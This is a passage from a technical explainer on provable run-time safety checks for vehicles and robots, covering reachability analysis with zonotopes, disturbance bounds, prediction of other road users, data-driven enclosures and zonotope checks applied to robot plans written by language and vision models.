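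For linear plants, *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* shows that the total size is a linear function of the scaling of W and V, so a standard solver can do the search easily. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) also describes simpler methods. A program can enlarge the sets step by step until all measurements fit. If it has estimates of the full state, it can take the smallest boxes that contain all prediction errors and all measurement errors.

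*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) applies conformance to a pole balanced on a cart, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. Its method attributes all the identified uncertainty to W, fixes the centre of W in advance and only scales the generators. A poorly chosen centre can therefore make W larger than necessary. If the brakes always deliver 0.1 m/s² less than the model assumes, a W centred on zero must also include an excess of 0.1 m/s² that never occurs. Even for a given centre, the paper doesn't guarantee the smallest possible W, because W must also account for deviations that build up over several steps.

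### Why a good fit does not cover future runs

A single measurement outside its reachable set shows that the bounds are too small, but even if every recorded measurement falls inside, the bounds may still be too small for other runs.

Making the fitted sets as small as possible puts the most extreme recordings on their edge. Suppose that whether a run fits depends on a single number, such as its largest shortfall in braking. If 100 runs take place under the same conditions, the last one has a 1% chance of being the most extreme, and so of falling outside a bound fitted to the first 99. Engineers can add a margin, but they can't determine from the recordings how large it should be.

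Conditions also change, and recordings from dry roads don't show how wet brakes behave. A learned controller may do things that no test driver did, such as alternating rapidly between accelerating and braking, so the recordings should include runs in which it drives with the check running.

If the equation is missing something, adding it is better than enlarging W. For example, if the equation leaves out a delay of a tenth of a second in the brakes, the real car has none of the expected 5 m/s² of deceleration during that time. W would have to extend to 5 m/s² to cover this, but the check would then have to assume that the brakes might never work. Motor delays missing from the model were one reason the real robot of Jäger and colleagues strayed so far from its path.

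A program can keep testing whether the model conforms to the plant while the plant is running, and raise an alarm when a measurement leaves the predicted enclosure. Switching to the stored fallback after an alarm is sensible, but it is no longer provably safe because the fallback depends on the same model.

### Predicting other road users

Other vehicles are unsafe sets that move. To find out where they could go, Kochdumper and colleagues use set-based prediction, which applies reachability analysis to those vehicles. The drivers' intentions are unknown, so the prediction has to include every manoeuvre that the method's assumptions allow.

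Suppose another car is driving at 10 m/s, and its tyres can accelerate it at up to 8 m/s² in any direction. After t seconds it can be anywhere within 4t² metres of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. This radius is 4 cm after one control period of 0.1 s, but 4 m after one second, which is more than the width of a lane. After 2.2 s, about the time our car needs to stop, the radius is 19 m and the region covers the whole road, so the check would reject almost every action in traffic.

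The program can use traffic rules to keep the region smaller, by assuming that the other driver stays in lane, doesn't reverse and obeys the speed limit. The table shows where the other car could be after 2.2 s, ignoring its length and width.

| Assumption about the other car | Distance ahead of its starting point | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Only the limits of the tyres | 2.6 to 41.4 m | up to 19 m |
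| Stays in lane and does not reverse | 6.3 to 41.4 m | within the lane |
| Also keeps to 50 km/h | 6.3 to 29.6 m | within the lane |
| Exceeds 50 km/h by at most 20% | 6.3 to 33.9 m | within the lane |
| Keeps its velocity | 22 m | none |

If the other driver swerves across the line, the car leaves its predicted region and the proof no longer holds. The program can detect this at the next measurement and stop assuming that this driver stays in lane. It will then probably reject the next proposal and start the stored fallback. But it verified that fallback under the same assumption, so the fallback may also end in a collision. The only remaining guarantee is the one described earlier, that our car is not at fault.

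Many planners assume that other road users keep their velocity. This leaves much more room to drive than a worst-case prediction, and the error over a single control period is only a few centimetres, but over a braking manoeuvre it can grow large enough to cause a collision. Suppose our car follows another at 10 m/s with a gap of one metre. Under the constant-velocity assumption, the gap is safe and the check accepts coasting. But if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 6.3 m, while our car may need 11.8 m. A worst-case prediction would therefore require a gap of at least 5.5 m.

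No prediction covers a road user whom the sensors miss. Selim and colleagues assume that obstacles stand still and that the robot senses them all instantly. For sensors with limited range, they point out that engineers can calculate a minimum detection distance from the robot's top speed and braking distance. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van could be closer than that. To be safe, the program would have to allow for someone stepping out of any hidden area.

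### Enclosures from data instead of equations

Sometimes nobody has a usable equation for the plant. Selim and colleagues, and later Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, compute enclosures from recordings that each contain a state, an action and the next state. In the version by Hafez and colleagues, the program does the following in each step:

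1. It fits a linear model to the recordings, centred on the planned state and action.
2. It finds the largest errors of this fit over all recordings and encloses them in a box.
3. It adds another box for the gaps between recordings.
4. It applies the linear model to the current zonotope, then adds both boxes and the noise set W.

The box in step 3 depends on two numbers, the Lipschitz constant L and the covering radius r. The constant L limits how much the next state can change per unit of change in the current state or action. The radius r is the greatest distance from any state and action to the nearest recording.

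So the method still needs a bound on the noise, and it replaces the equation with assumptions about L and r. Hafez and colleagues estimate L as the steepest slope between recorded points. Without noise, this estimate can never exceed the true L, but it can be too low. They assume there is enough data to prevent this. Selim and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples needed for a good estimate rises steeply with the number of variables.

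The box also seems too small. Hafez and colleagues extend it by Lr/2 in each direction, but the output at a distance r from the nearest recording can differ from the recorded output by Lr. For example, if L = 1 and the recordings at inputs −1 and 1 both have output 0, the fitted line is zero everywhere and passes through both. Between them, the true output could rise to almost 1, but the box allows for only 0.5.

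The method in *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) needs no recordings made in advance. It keeps a zonotope of all the models that could be correct and updates it with every measurement.

For a car, the unknown could be the strength θ of the brakes relative to the command. Suppose that θ lies within 1 ± 0.2. The program commands 5 m/s² and measures 4.5 ± 0.25 m/s². It moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement, by a gain K, here 0.16:

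- new centre: (1 − 0.16 × 5) × 1 + 0.16 × 4.5 = 0.92
- new half-width: (1 − 0.16 × 5) × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.08

The brakes are now known to deliver between 84% and 100% of the command. The program also enlarges the old uncertainty slightly in every update to follow gradual changes such as wear.

The method requires known bounds on the noise and on how fast the plant changes, as well as varied actions. Data from a car that only coasts provide no information about its brakes, and the regular enlargement increases the uncertainty about them over time. This matters for a run-time check because a fallback that rarely brakes may depend on old information when it has to brake.

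*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps only the models that agree with both the old and the new data. The set of models can never grow, which makes the enclosures tighter over time. But this assumes the plant doesn't change. If the brakes wear, the program may already have discarded the model that is now correct. The word "exact" in the title refers to the set operations, not to the plant's true reachable set.

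### Hard and probabilistic bounds

So far, W has been a hard bound that the disturbance never exceeds. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, object that such a bound has to cover even rare outliers, which makes the enclosures too large. They describe the disturbance as a bounded part plus a Gaussian part, which has no largest possible value. To obtain an ordinary zonotope, the program cuts off the Gaussian part at γ standard deviations:

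γ = √2 · erf⁻¹((1 − δ)^(1/n))

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, n is the number of variables, and δ is the accepted probability that the disturbance lies outside the set. For δ = 1%, γ is 2.58 with one variable and 3.19 with seven.

An engineer has to check what the probability refers to. If a bound holds with 99% probability in each of 23 independent steps, the probability that it holds throughout the flowpipe is only 79%. Even if the bounds hold in 99.999% of checks, they will fail about 0.7 times an hour on average in a car that makes 20 checks a second. Most of those failures would do no harm, because the car is rarely so close to an obstacle that it needs the whole margin.

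Zhang and colleagues prefer hard bounds for tasks such as collision avoidance, partly because an assumed probability distribution may be wrong. But a hard bound fitted to 99 test runs is also a statistical estimate. The proof assumes the bound always holds and gives no estimate of how often it will fail.

### Wider bounds and more false alarms

The safest response to this doubt would be to widen every bound. The table shows how much free distance the check would require before letting the car coast at 10 m/s.

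| Disturbance bound | Distance required |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s² | 11.8 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 12.6 m |
| 1 m/s² | 14.1 m |
| 2 m/s² | 18.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 56.3 m |
| 5 m/s² | no distance is enough |

A bound of 1 m/s² covers wet brakes that slow the car at only 4 m/s², but it makes the car brake more than two metres earlier than necessary on a dry road. With much wider bounds, the learned controller rarely drives the car, as in the race-car simulations of Musau and colleagues.

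Bounds that depend on the conditions reduce false alarms. The car could use a bound of 0.2 m/s² on dry roads and 1 m/s² when its rain sensor detects rain, although the proof then also depends on the sensor. Estimating the bounds during operation, as on the drone mentioned earlier, also reduces false alarms. But after a long calm, the estimate may be smallest just before a gust arrives.

### Robot plans from language and vision models

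Hafez and colleagues run their data-driven check on plans that a language model writes for a robot. If a plan could lead to a collision, the program tries to adjust it and uses a backup plan if that fails. It runs the check only when an obstacle is within a set distance, so it relies on sensing obstacles in time.

In the two-robot system of Dwedar and colleagues, the language model's proposals go through the zonotope check, so a bad proposal cannot invalidate the proof. But the map comes from another unverified model, a vision-language model that marks obstacles and passable floor in the four-legged robot's camera image. The program projects these regions onto the ground, assuming that the floor is flat and the camera is correctly calibrated. The small car has no camera, so it depends entirely on this map. The program checks the format of the vision model's output, but it cannot check whether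 the model has missed a person.

In one test, the robot faced a descending staircase. Over 361 decisions, the program rejected all 3,249 candidate paths only because they left the corridor of passable floor. None of them touched an obstacle. The vision model also produces the corridor, so if it had mistaken the stairs for floor, the program could have accepted a path down them.

Dwedar and colleagues enlarge each obstacle to allow for errors in its position. The vision model's confidence is a poor guide to how large this margin should be. Its confidence was highest for people, at 0.87 on average, so a margin based on confidence alone would have been smallest around them, although they were also the closest objects, at an average distance of 0.91 m. The formula therefore adds separate terms for other errors. It has no term for a person's movement, although the paper describes the margin as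 covering it. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 2.1 m during the flowpipe's 1.5 s horizon.

The timing is also unclear. Dwedar and colleagues estimate that a complete cycle takes 1.2 s, including 0.75 s for the vision model, but they have not measured it. Yet they report 1,953 decisions in 65.1 s, or one every 33 ms, so many successive decisions probably used the same description of the scene. In the scenario with a moving person, the robots accepted commands up to 2 s old, although the flowpipe's horizon is shorter than 2 s.

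The program withheld motion in 60.2% of all decisions. Dwedar and colleagues don't report how many of these were false alarms. They describe a comparison with the check switched off but have not yet carried it out, so nobody knows how many collisions the check prevented.
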